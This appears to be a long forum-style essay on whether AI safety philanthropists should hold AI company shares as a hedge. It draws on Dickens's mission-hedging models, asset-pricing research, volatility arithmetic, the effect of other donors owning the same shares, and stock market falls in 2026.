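Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson reject the deadline itself in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. They think investment returns of 10 to 100 times are plausible, and argue that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. AI workers could by then replace human staff, so L would shrink because organizations would no longer have to wait to hire people.

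*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) suggests a related reason to hold capital when advanced AI is invented. In its growth model, each household's wealth at that moment determines how much automated labor it controls. The model is about households, but a foundation that wanted to employ AI systems as researchers would have the same reason to be rich then.

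MacAskill worries that his argument fails if good philanthropy depends on learning from successive real-world attempts, which extra AI labor can't speed up. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, objects that people would already have lost influence in the world he describes. Waiting looks better for work such as defenses against engineered diseases than for alignment, because funders can't safely hand alignment research to AI workers until those workers are trustworthy, and much of the early money is meant to make them so.

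### When AI advances and the shares fall

A serious accident is probably the worst case for a funder who holds AI shares. Suppose a leading company's system causes a disaster and the company faces lawsuits and a shutdown order. The funder's budget collapses just as the danger becomes obvious, politicians want advice, and safety groups could use money at once.

Strict regulation weakens the hedge less. If the rules work, they reduce the danger and give researchers more time, so the funder loses money in a future where it needs less. If the rules apply in only one country and development moves elsewhere, the shares fall without any reduction in the danger.

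The effect of a rival's victory depends on which company the funder owns shares in. Someone who holds Anthropic shares because they think Anthropic is unusually careful will be richest if Anthropic wins, when they think the danger is lower, and poorer if a reckless competitor wins, when they think it is higher. For this funder, the shares are the opposite of a hedge. Shares in the competitor would be a better hedge, as would shares in chipmakers that sell to every AI company.

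Shareholders might also miss out when their company succeeds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that a government might nationalize a company that built transformative AI, or that the company might have promised to give away profits above some limit. They add that the winner might be a private company whose shares ordinary investors can't buy. Anthropic's listing weakens that concern, though OpenAI is still private.

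Shares in AI companies become worthless if AI causes human extinction, but this loss doesn't count against holding them as a hedge, since nobody can make grants after extinction either. The price that matters to a funder is the one in the years before, while the funder can still sell.

### What a crash would probably mean

*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a short 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reverses the case for hedging. It argues that donations are most needed if advanced AI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably crash in the same futures. Donors who own a lot of AI stock would therefore have money when AI "goes smoothly" and lose it when the need is urgent. The post also gives the obvious reply, that a crash would most likely mean AI had turned out weaker than investors expected.

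The disagreement comes down to how often a crash would be a dangerous one. If AI shares can only do well or crash, the hedging term is positive when a dollar does more good, on average, after a rise than after a crash. Let a dollar do 2 units of good after a rise, 1 unit after a crash caused by weak AI and 4 units after a dangerous crash, such as one that follows an accident. If a fraction s of crashes are dangerous, a dollar does an average of

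$$4s + 1(1-s) = 1 + 3s$$

units after a crash. This is less than 2 as long as s is below one third. On these numbers, the hedge works if more than two thirds of crashes come from weak AI. If some of the gains after a rise arrive too late, and a dollar there does only 1.5 units of good, the hedge fails once one crash in six is dangerous.

The author answers the reply by pointing to technical evidence that AI is powerful. That evidence makes a crash caused by weak AI less likely. But AI shares could also crash when AI is powerful, if competition forces down prices and profits or if investors paid too much. Internet shares crashed in 2000 while use of the internet kept growing. After such a crash, AI would be about as dangerous as before, so a dollar would do around 2 units of good, the same as after a rise. Crashes like this would weaken the hedge but not reverse it.

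A crash still looks more likely to come from weak AI or disappointing profits than from an accident or a reckless rival's victory. That supports holding some AI shares, but gives less support to holding only AI shares, because a funder who did so would have very little money after any crash, and other safety donors with the same stock would be short of money too.

### What asset-pricing research adds

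Economists have studied what investors would do if they expected transformative AI, and their answers bear on whether AI shares would rise when safety money is worth most. Chow and colleagues start with real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future, or to die before then. Either expectation should push real rates up.

Higher rates make future profits worth less today, so news of fast growth could lower the average share price. In a standard model, the real rate is ρ + g/ψ, where ρ is impatience, g is growth and ψ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. If profits grow as fast as the economy, shares trade at this multiple of their yearly payout:

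$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{\rho + g\left(\frac{1}{\psi}-1\right)}$$

With ρ at 4%, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% lowers the multiple from about 17 to 11 if ψ is 0.5, but increases it from about 33 to 67 if ψ is 2. (The paper's text has prices falling when ψ is above one, which contradicts the formula, but its example, with ψ at 0.1, fits.) Economists disagree about ψ, so a funder can't assume that a broad stock fund would rise on news of faster AI. Shares in AI companies are more likely to rise because those companies' profits should grow faster than the economy.

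*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares for a similar but selfish reason. In the model, a sudden AI breakthrough raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household 25% poorer. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level and other companies' to 1.2 times. Households can't buy founders' private stakes, so they bid up public AI shares as partial insurance against losing their livelihoods. AI agents wrote most of the paper as an experiment, and Chen warns that one proposition is wrong as written, though the pricing results don't depend on it.

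If a breakthrough has a 1% chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If a fifth of breakthroughs cause extinction, those multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0. Extinction risk lowers the price of AI shares by 23% and of other shares by 10%, because investors place no value on payoffs they won't live to receive.

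AI shares would protect a safety funder against news that AI is coming sooner, but would lose value on news that AI is deadlier than expected. If both kinds of news arrive together, the model suggests that the news about timing affects the shares' value more. Raising the yearly chance of a breakthrough from 0.5% to 1% and the extinction risk from zero to 20% still lifts the AI multiple from 15.5 to 20.5. The model also implies that hedging is costly, as it is with polluting firms, because other investors already pay extra for the shares.

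It is harder to tell what markets expect. In a forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. If markets are underestimating it, a funder has a reason besides hedging to own AI shares. The question was still unresolved in March 2026, when Halperin discussed it on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

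Bond prices have even moved the other way. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

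In a simple model, the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth, or a fall of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations that fit with faster growth. For instance, AI gains might go to wealthy households that save a lot and buy safe bonds, or might improve the government's finances. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

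A funder who sells AI shares to buy long-term government bonds may therefore keep a little exposure to AI progress. If yields fall by 0.1 percentage points, the price of a 20-year bond that pays no interest before maturity rises by about 2%. But Chow and colleagues argue that yields would rise sharply if investors came to expect explosive growth or extinction. A rise of three percentage points would cut that bond's price by more than 40%. Short-term bonds would avoid most of that loss.

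## Testing whether AI shares are a good enough hedge

Even if safety grants do more good when AI advances fast, AI shares may follow AI progress too loosely to be worth their risk. Michael Dickens tried to quantify this in two 2022 essays. The first built a general model of mission-correlated investing, and the second, *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, applied it to AI. He was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not put their next dollar into a hedge.

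### What the model compares

Dickens imagines a funder with a large position in a few companies, often a founder's own stock. The funder sells a little of it and can buy either the diversified portfolio with the highest return for its risk or a hedge made of AI companies' shares.

| Asset | Expected return | Volatility | Correlation with AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present holding | 7% | 30% | 0.2 |
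| Diversified: global market portfolio | 5% | 9% | 0.0 |
| Diversified: factor portfolio | 9% | 13% | −0.1 |
| Hedge: AI shares | 7% | 25% | Varied |

The global market portfolio holds the world's shares and bonds. The factor portfolio favors cheap shares and shares that have recently risen, and follows price trends in futures markets. Dickens expects a much higher return from the factor portfolio, but many investors would doubt his 9% figure, so the global market portfolio is the fairer test.

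The funder starts with half its money in its current holding, half in the diversified portfolio and nothing in the hedge. Dickens calculates which purchase adds more expected good per dollar. He considers only the next dollar because he thought effective altruist donors would need at least ten years to reach their ideal mix, and until then they need to know which change to make first.

He mostly assumes that the value of a dollar rises in proportion to AI progress. Under that assumption, hedging helps only if AI can progress faster or slower than people expect, and the average speed of progress doesn't affect the answer. If everyone knows AI will improve by 40% a year, money becomes more useful by the same amount in every future, so the funder gains nothing by moving money from one future to another.

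### How much AI progress varies

Dickens estimated the volatility of progress in three ways. Industry revenue gave him the most data but was the least related to AI. Across 66 industries from 1973 to 2013, yearly revenue growth had a volatility of 17.6% when he weighted industries by market value, and 19.9% after he subtracted overall market growth.

His second source was a database of AI test scores kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It covers areas such as chess, Atari games, image recognition and language tasks. From 1985 to 2019, improvement averaged 10.7% a year, with a volatility of 15.4%. In 2015–2019 the average was 40.6% a year but volatility was almost the same, so progress was faster and about as predictable.

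Forecasts come closest to what a safety funder cares about. Dickens used a Metaculus question on when the first artificial general intelligence would arrive. He treated the inverse of the years remaining as a growth rate, so a forecast of 20 years counts as progress of 5% a year. On that measure, forecasters differed by 8.9%, and the community's forecast varied by 4.3% over time. (His text gives 8.6% and 4.1%, a difference too small to matter.) The variation over time is the relevant figure because a hedge has to respond when expectations change.

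The five estimates average about 13%. Dickens also tried inferring progress from the size of AI models. One version gave a volatility of 51%, but he attributed that to a small sample.

### How closely shares follow progress

In 2022 Dickens could not directly measure the correlation between AI shares and AI progress. Google and the other companies doing the best AI research earned most of their money from other businesses, and all but one of the funds specializing in AI shares were less than four years old.

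He therefore measured how closely an industry's shares follow its revenue. The average correlation was 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 once he removed the effect of the overall market. He then compared an index of semiconductor companies with the AI test scores from 2008 to 2021 and found a correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The semiconductor index was more strongly correlated with growth in the computing power used to train large models, at 0.33 compared with 0.20 for the S&P 500.

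Dickens concluded that a simple hedge has a correlation of about 0.2, or 0.3 at best. He thought a carefully chosen basket probably could not get above 0.4, and he put an 85% chance on the maximum being 0.5 or lower. In the first essay he had considered values up to 0.9, which he later called too optimistic.

These figures are much less precise than their two decimal places suggest. With about fourteen yearly observations, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with any true value from roughly −0.4 to 0.6. Telling a true correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.5 would take about 35 years of data, so a funder will have to choose a number largely by judgment.

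### The correlation a hedge needs

Against the global market portfolio, Dickens found that hedging wins only above a certain correlation, which depends on how volatile progress is. A standard approximation shows where his thresholds come from. Moving a dollar from the diversified portfolio m to the hedge h is worthwhile if

$$(\mu_h-\mu_m)+\gamma\left[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_p)-\mathrm{Cov}(r_h,r_p)\right]+\rho\,\sigma_h\,\sigma_b>0$$

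where μ is expected return, r_p is the return on everything the funder owns now, σ_b is the volatility of AI progress and ρ is the hedge's correlation with it. The last term is the mission-correlated return from the earlier formula. Risk aversion, γ, measures how fast extra money loses its value. Doubling a budget halves the good done by the last dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

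Dickens compares the two investments both at 30% volatility, using borrowed money to reach it. With his inputs, the hedge then returns 8% a year and the global market portfolio returns 12%, so the first term is −4 percentage points. The second term is +2.7 points if γ is 2, because the hedge moves less closely with what the funder already owns than the market portfolio does. The mission-correlated return would have to make up the remaining 1.3 points.

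| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed, according to Dickens | Approximation, γ = 2 | Approximation, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 15% | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 5% | No plausible value | 0.87 | Impossible |

Dickens gives risk aversion as 1.5 in his list of inputs but 2 in the appendix, where he says he chose 2 "to be generous toward mission hedging". His published thresholds are consistent with a value of 2. With 1.5, hedging would need a correlation of 0.44 at 15% volatility, which is more than he thought a careful investor could achieve.

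The hedge needs a correlation of about 0.33 when volatility is at its average of about 13% and γ is 2. A simple basket's correlation is too low, but a very good basket might reach that level. Hedging did worse than the factor portfolio even with optimistic values for both volatility and correlation.

(One result in the essay doesn't fit the others. At 51% volatility, Dickens reports that hedging needs a correlation of 0.4, but more volatile progress should lower the bar. The approximation gives less than 0.1.)

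A funder could try to get around this problem with a custom contract. Dickens considered an "AI progress swap", sold by a bank, that would gain value when AI progress sped up and lose value when it slowed. Its correlation with the mission target could be close to 1. If the swap tracked progress one for one, its volatility would also be 15%, and the hedging benefit would be 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25% of the contract's face value a year. If the bank charged more than that, the funder would be better off without the swap. New kinds of contract tend to be expensive, and Dickens thought this one would cost too much. The two sides would also have to agree on a measure of AI progress that neither could dispute or manipulate.

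### Borrowing to invest as the rival strategy

The case against hedging depends mostly on the leveraged portfolio's 12% return. Without leverage, the global market portfolio earns 5%, less than AI shares. But its volatility is so low that a funder can borrow $2.33 for every dollar of its own before volatility reaches 30%. At an interest rate of 2%, the funder then earns 3.33 × 5% − 2.33 × 2%, or 12%. AI shares are so volatile that the funder can borrow only 20 cents per dollar, which gives a return of 8%.

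Dickens argues that adding leverage to a diversified portfolio is the most valuable change philanthropic investors can make, since few of them borrow at all. Even if AI moves faster than expected, the leveraged portfolio may well earn more than the hedge.

That strategy also risks very large losses. Dickens calculated what various portfolios would have lost with enough leverage to reach 30% volatility. A portfolio of US shares would have lost 96% between 1929 and 1932, and one of shares in other developed countries would have lost 80% between 2007 and 2009. Even a mixture of strategies would have lost 83% in the late 1930s. A foundation that lost that much would have to drop most of its grantees, and its board would probably abandon the strategy when prices were near their lowest.

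The strategy also depends on cheap credit. Dickens assumed a 2% borrowing rate because a large broker charged between 1.6% and 1.8% in May 2022. If borrowing cost 4% and nothing else changed, the leveraged global portfolio would return only 7.3% and the hedge 7.6%. The approximation would then favor hedging even at a correlation of zero. But if expected returns also rose by two points, the original four-point gap between expected returns and borrowing costs would be restored. A funder redoing the calculation should therefore use the current gap.

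The 30% target may also be too risky. Dickens describes it as somewhat arbitrary. He used leverage to invest 3.3 times the funder's own money in the global portfolio, but the usual formula for the best amount of leverage gives 1.9 times, with γ at 2 and interest at 2%.

### When money compounds until advanced AI arrives

Hedging does even worse in Dickens's "compound-until-AGI" version, where wealth compounds until transformative AI arrives. Each additional dollar the funder has at that date adds less to the chance of solving alignment than the one before. Only implausible inputs, such as a hedge volatility of 300%, favored putting the next dollar into the hedge.

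This is because a higher yearly return matters more the longer it compounds. If AI arrives after 5 years, a portfolio earning 12% ends up with 20% more money on average than one earning 8%. If AI arrives after 22 years, which was the median Metaculus forecast when Dickens wrote, the first portfolio ends up with more than twice as much. The hedge pays most if AI arrives soon, when even a large yearly gain has had little time to compound.

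Dickens thought this version might be more accurate than the linear one. But it leaves out grants made before transformative AI arrives, and a funder that pays for research every year can spend gains on its shares long before then.

### Why the ideal portfolio can still include a hedge

In the first essay, Dickens concluded that mission-correlated investments should eventually account for 5–20% of the risk in an altruistic investor's portfolio. The second essay is consistent with this because it addresses a funder's next purchase rather than the portfolio it should end up with.

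In the first essay, the hedge is AI shares combined with a bet against the wider market. The combination has no correlation with the diversified portfolio and an expected return of zero. The best holdings, as multiples of the funder's wealth, are then

$$w_{\text{diversified}}=\frac{\mu}{\gamma\sigma^2}\qquad w_{\text{hedge}}=\frac{\rho\,\sigma_b}{\gamma\,\sigma_h}$$

Dickens sets μ at 8% and the volatility of both investments at 18%. If γ is 1.5, progress volatility is 20% and the correlation is 0.25, the funder should hold 1.65 times its wealth in the diversified portfolio and 0.19 times in the hedge, which makes the hedge about 10% of the total. That share rises to 18% if the correlation is 0.5, and falls to about 5% if the correlation stays at 0.25 but progress volatility is 10%.

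The hedge is worth holding because the first dollars put into it add almost no risk to the whole portfolio. But a funder that has most of its wealth in one company and hasn't borrowed anything gains more at first from diversifying and adding leverage. The benefit of the hedge is also very small. It raised expected utility by 0.01% to 0.3% in the first essay.

Even the compound-until-AGI version allows for some hedging. With inputs that favored hedging, Dickens found that the best mix was 124% of wealth in the diversified portfolio and 18% in the hedge. But when he capped total investment at twice the funder's wealth in the linear version, the hedge's share fell to zero.

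A funder that decides not to hedge will still own some AI shares because they are part of the market. In Dickens's example from climate change, an ordinary investor would put 10% of its money into the oil company ExxonMobil and a hedger would put in 19%, so only the extra nine percentage points are the hedge.

### Where the result could change

A funder that can't borrow has to compare the investments without leverage. Dickens thought such a funder should probably hedge, since AI shares return 7% and the global market portfolio only 5%. But the extra return has little to do with AI, because a global stock fund with no bonds would also earn about 7%, at a volatility of roughly 15% instead of 25%. If the whole portfolio is in one or the other, the higher volatility of AI shares slows growth by about two percentage points a year. Their mission-correlated return adds 0.75 points if the correlation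 is 0.2 and progress volatility is 15%, or 2.5 points if the correlation is 0.5 and progress volatility is 20%. A funder without leverage should therefore own plenty of shares, but it has only a modest reason to choose AI shares.

*Progress may become more volatile.* Two of Dickens's three estimates rely on past data and would miss a sudden acceleration. If volatility rose from 15% to 30%, the correlation needed would fall from 0.29 to 0.14, and even a simple basket would meet that threshold. Funders would still need the gains early enough to spend them, and Dickens put a 70% chance on a fast takeoff, which would leave too little time.

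*AI shares may beat the market.* On assumptions unfavorable to hedging (10% volatility and a correlation of 0.2), they would need to beat it by only about one percentage point a year to be a better purchase than the global market portfolio. To be a better purchase than the factor portfolio, they would need 10 points, or 3 on favorable assumptions. Expected return affects the answer more than anything else in the model. At 15% volatility, one extra point of return matters as much as an extra 0.27 of correlation.

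Dickens was less sure about this question and gave a 60% chance that safety donors should not own extra AI shares for any reason. In a comment under the essay, he sketched a rule for acting on the belief that listed companies would drive a slow takeoff. He put a 35% chance on such a takeoff happening and leaving time to spend the money, and ended up holding only about one percentage point more in the largest technology companies than the market does.

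*The measures of progress may be poor.* Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, has argued that test scores are almost useless for judging how close AI is to human level. Dickens replied that share prices might follow real progress better than they follow the scores. The mathematics partly supports him. If a score is real progress plus random noise, the noise lowers the measured correlation and raises the measured volatility by the same factor. Hedging depends on the product of the two, so this kind of error does no harm. A worse problem is that nobody knows whether a 15% improvement on tests makes a dollar spent on AI safety 15% more useful, or 2%, or 50%.

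Dickens tried to choose values that favored hedging wherever he was unsure, and was 90% confident that his minor inputs favored it overall. He also thought there was a 20% chance that he had missed something critical.

### What has changed since 2022

The inputs are now mostly out of date. The revenue data end in 2013, most of the test scores end in 2019, and the forecasts date from April 2022.

The forecast-based volatility is probably much too low for a funder that now expects advanced AI within a few years. Under Dickens's method, shortening the forecast from 22 years to 21 raises the rate of progress by 0.2 percentage points, while shortening it from 4 years to 3 raises it by 8 points, about 40 times as much. This strengthens the case for hedging, though a funder that expects advanced AI in three years also has much less time to spend what it earns.

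Funders can also buy shares whose value depends almost entirely on frontier AI, which they couldn't do in 2022. Anthropic listed far too recently for anyone to estimate a correlation. The Chinese AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax listed earlier, and their shares show how a more focused hedge can fail. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares price changes around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that came close to the best available at the time.

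| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek reported very low training costs, so investors expected companies to need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell. Kimi K3 cost about as much to use as other leading models, and it mainly threatened companies that sold little besides similar models. Shares in Chinese conglomerates with large AI laboratories, such as Alibaba and Tencent, fell less than 2%.

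A cheap and capable model that anyone can download probably makes a safety funder's grants more urgent, yet AI shares fell both times. An equal split among the five American companies in the table would have lost about 4% in each episode. That is a much smaller loss than from holding only Nvidia in 2025 or only Zhipu in 2026, but a good hedge would have risen. Taboga cautions that other news affected prices on those days, including company earnings and, in 2026, renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Demand for AI chips kept growing after DeepSeek's release, so shares that fall in the short term may still be a reasonable hedge over several years.

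There seems to be no newer estimate of the yearly correlation between AI shares and AI capability. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) is the closest recent work, but it measures AI use rather than capability. It tracks weekly use of more than 400 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to AI companies. It combines growth in text processed, money spent and number of users into one index, then measures how each US stock moved with that index over the previous 13 weeks, after adjusting for overall market movements.

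Technology shares as a group had almost no exposure to the index. Retailers had the most, and the chipmaker AMD was among the large companies with the most negative exposure. A funder that buys technology shares may therefore have little protection, at least against growth in AI use.

Choosing shares by their measured exposure might work better. From March 2024 to March 2026, the fifth of stocks with the highest exposure beat the lowest fifth by 0.6% a week. In windows of about a week around 29 major model releases, the gap was 1.7%. But each stock's exposure was estimated from only 13 weeks of data, which is very little. Borri and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.37 between the index and a typical stock in the top group, and sorting thousands of stocks this way would produce a correlation about that high by chance. The later returns suggest that the ranking contains some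 real information, but they don't show that a funder could buy the top group and have a reliable hedge for years. The portfolios in the study also changed every week.

Higher prices for AI shares could matter more than any of this. Dickens assumed the hedge would earn as much as the US stock market. If, as Chen argues, investors already pay extra for AI shares as insurance, the shares' future returns may be lower. A return one percentage point below the market's would raise the correlation needed at 15% volatility from 0.29 to 0.56, above Dickens's ceiling.

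An AI-exposed funder differs most from Dickens's funder in its starting portfolio. Dickens's funder owns no hedge and is deciding whether to buy some, while a founder or employee of an AI company may own almost nothing but AI shares. Suppose all of a funder's money is in a basket of AI shares with a volatility of 25%, and it can't borrow. Even with a correlation of 0.5 and progress volatility of 20%, under the approximation with γ at 2, the first dollar moved into the global market portfolio has a risk-adjusted return about 5 percentage points a year higher than if it stayed in AI shares. If the money is all in one company with a volatility of 40%, which Dickens considers typical of large companies, the advantage is more than 20 points.

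## Deciding how much to move out of AI shares

Even if moving the first dollar out of a single company gains 20 percentage points a year, the funder still has to decide how many more to move. That depends on how risky the company is, what other safety donors own, and whether holding the shares helps AI companies or biases the funder. Some arguments support moving money out of one company, and others support moving it out of the AI industry.

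### How most single stocks turn out

*Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) found that most US stocks since 1926 had returned less over their whole lives than one-month loans to the US government. The best 4% of companies accounted for the stock market's entire net gain over those loans.

In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, Bessembinder (2026) extended the record to 2025 and found that gains were even more concentrated in a few companies. The market as a whole returned 10.1% a year and Treasury bills 3.3%, but the median stock lost 6.9% over its lifetime. About 59% of companies left their shareholders worse off than Treasury bills would have. Another 37% together gained just enough to cancel those losses. The remaining 1,082 companies produced the whole net gain of $91 trillion, and 46 of them produced half of it.

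A holder of Anthropic shares can fairly reply that Anthropic is not a typical stock. Bessembinder's median counts a tiny mining company as heavily as Apple, and he attributes the poor record of recent decades partly to a surge of young, small companies joining the market. A company worth about $2 trillion is much less likely to disappear than they are, but it also has less room to grow, since a hundredfold gain would make it worth more than all the world's listed companies today.

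In the same data, Nvidia alone produced 9.3% of the net gain from 2017 to 2025. An investor who owned the whole market shared in that gain without having to pick Nvidia in advance, so it is not in itself a reason to favor AI shares.

### What volatility costs

When Dickens objected to Vollmer's estimate of the value of hedging, he was relying on a standard result about compounding. If returns vary randomly from year to year, then approximately

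$$\text{compound return} = \text{average return} - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

where σ is the volatility. In his example, the market has a volatility of 15% and compounds at 5% a year, so its average return is 5% + 1.1%, or about 6.1%. An AI portfolio with the same average return and a volatility of 30% loses 4.5 points to volatility and compounds at only 1.6%.

The table applies this to a funder with $100 million, keeping the average return at 6.1% and compounding continuously.

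| Volatility | Compound return | Median value after five years | Chance of losing more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (broad market) | 5.0% | $128m | Under 1% |
| 25% | 3.0% | $116m | 7% |
| 30% (AI portfolio) | 1.6% | $108m | 12% |
| 40% | −1.9% | $91m | 25% |
| 60% | −11.9% | $55m | 47% |

The average value after five years is $136 million in every row, but at high volatility a few enormous gains keep the average up while most outcomes are poor. A funder whose thousandth grant does as much good as its first could look only at the average. The compound return is the right measure for a funder whose impact grows with the logarithm of its spending.

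AI shares may have a higher average return than the market. To compound as fast as the market, they would need an extra 3.4 percentage points a year if their volatility is 30%, and an extra 17 points if it is 60%.

A volatility of 60% is realistic for one AI company. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warned safety organizations in 2024 to prepare for a crash in AI stocks. Nvidia had fallen by about 60% in 2022 and by more than half in 2018. Its option prices implied a volatility of about 60%, from which Todd calculated a 15% chance of another halving within a year. (Options are contracts to buy or sell shares later at a fixed price.)

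One of Todd's readers thought the options implied only a 5% chance of a large fall. That reader had used an option's *delta*, the change in its price when the share moves by a dollar, but delta understates that chance when a stock is volatile. At 60% volatility and 5% interest, the standard formula gives a delta of about 6% and a probability of about 17%, so Todd's figure was reasonable.

### When other donors own the same shares

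A donor with $1 million barely affects how much safety research gets done. If that donor loses half the money, each remaining dollar does about as much good as before, so volatility by itself matters little. How much money other donors have matters much more. If the other donors own Anthropic shares and the price doubles, they can fund the best projects themselves. If the price collapses, good projects lose their funding, and a donor with cash can fund them. A small donor who also holds Anthropic shares will be rich when the best projects are already funded and poor when good projects need money.

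In *When to diversify?*, Jonathan Harris expresses this as a mission-correlated return. The central estimate is −10% a year (range −24% to −2%) for a risky company that makes up 30% of everything effective altruist donors own. For AI shares held by an AI safety funder, it is about +1% (range 0.4% to 3%). Harris calls the numbers illustrative and asks readers not to take them literally.

A short calculation gives nearly the same −10%. Suppose the good done by the whole field grows with the logarithm of its spending, and a fraction s of its money is in one company. When the shares rise by 10%, the field's budget rises by s times 10%, and the value of an extra dollar falls by about the same proportion. The mission-correlated returns are then

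$$\text{company: } -s\,\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{another asset } j\text{: } -s\,\rho_j\,\sigma\,\sigma_j$$

where σ is the company's volatility, σ_j is the other asset's, and ρ_j is the correlation between the two. If s is 30% and σ is 60%, the company's figure is −10.8%. The table compares it with other places for the same dollar and adds Harris's 1% for hedging to both kinds of AI shares. The volatilities and correlations are guesses.

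| Where the dollar is | Volatility | Correlation with the company | Effect of shared wealth | Effect of hedging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 60% | 1 | −10.8% | +1% | −9.8% |
| Other AI shares | 30% | 0.5 | −2.7% | +1% | −1.7% |
| Broad stock market | 15% | 0.5 | −1.4% | 0 | −1.4% |

A small donor who swaps shares in the company for other AI shares gains about 8 points a year, and then moving to the broad market adds almost nothing. The second move gains more if safety donors also own a lot of other AI stock, as the OpenAI Foundation does. If another 30% of the field's money were in other AI shares, it would gain about 2 points.

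The result depends heavily on s, which should count only money that will go to safety. Much of the stock that Anthropic's founders have pledged may go elsewhere. If Anthropic stock supplies only 5% of the field's future budget, the penalty for holding it falls to 1.8% a year. Donors can also reduce this penalty by spending steadily through good and bad years.

Another reply is that a crash in AI shares might mean AI is less dangerous, so the field would need less money. But if all the field's money were in shares that fell by half, each remaining dollar would do twice as much good, and the danger would have to halve to cancel that out. Todd thought a 50% fall might add a couple of years to his AI timelines but would barely change how many resources he thought AI safety deserved, which implies that a dollar would do more good after the crash.

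### Stein-Perlman's comparison

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI safety, asked in 2026, when Anthropic was still private, where philanthropists should invest their next dollar. His model compared a dollar in Anthropic with a dollar in other AI investments, assuming that both had the same expected return and were not closely correlated. With equal returns, the main difference is that philanthropists already own Anthropic shares. They will have more money in futures where Anthropic beats other AI companies, so an extra dollar does less good in those futures. He warned that nobody had tried to find faults in the model and that some of its inputs were unstable.

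He thought another argument was about five times as important, though some of his collaborators disagreed. This argument is that other AI investments can earn more than Anthropic, mostly because investors can borrow to buy them. If donors were investing from scratch, he would put only a small fraction of their money in Anthropic, and might use leverage for that part as well.

He also considered whether money would be more useful to safety donors if Anthropic succeeded. They might get better access to the leading models and turn money into AI labor more easily. But Anthropic would do some of the easier safety research itself, leaving harder problems for philanthropy. He judged the overall effect on investment decisions negligible.

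When a reader asked which investments he had in mind, Stein-Perlman named some, such as the hedge fund Situational Awareness, options on a fund of chip shares, and AI stocks bought with borrowed money, but admitted that he couldn't yet make a persuasive case for them. Another reader guessed that Anthropic stock was two to three times as risky as an ordinary fund of AI or chip shares. If so, an investor could borrow heavily to buy more of the fund before taking as much risk as someone holding Anthropic stock.

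Suppose an AI fund has a volatility of 30% and an expected return of 12%, and the funder can borrow at 6%. If the funder borrows enough to invest twice its own money, the volatility rises to 60% and the expected return to 18%, so Anthropic shares would need an expected return of 18% to match it. At the 2% interest rate that Dickens assumed in 2022, they would need 22%. Borrowing now costs much more. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.08% on December 2, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), and private investors generally pay more than the government does.

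The main weakness of this argument is that lenders can force a borrower to sell at a bad time. This happened to the fund Situational Awareness in July 2026, when its holdings fell in value, its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares.

### The falls of July and November 2026

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, doubled in the first half of the year (van Doorn, 2026, *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*). In July it fell 21%, its worst month since October 2008, and lost $2.2 trillion in value (Vlastelica, 2026, *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*). An investor who had held the index since January was still up by roughly 58%, but one who bought at the June peak, borrowing a dollar for every dollar of their own, was down about 46% before interest.

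In July, holding shares in many chip companies was much safer than holding only one that fell sharply. Sandisk, a memory maker that had risen 858% in the first half of the year, lost almost half its value that month and Intel lost 35%, but Nvidia and Broadcom rose. Owning shares outside the industry also helped. Early in the month, chip stocks lost 12% in two days while the Dow Jones index of large US companies hit a record, according to The Next Web's *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026).

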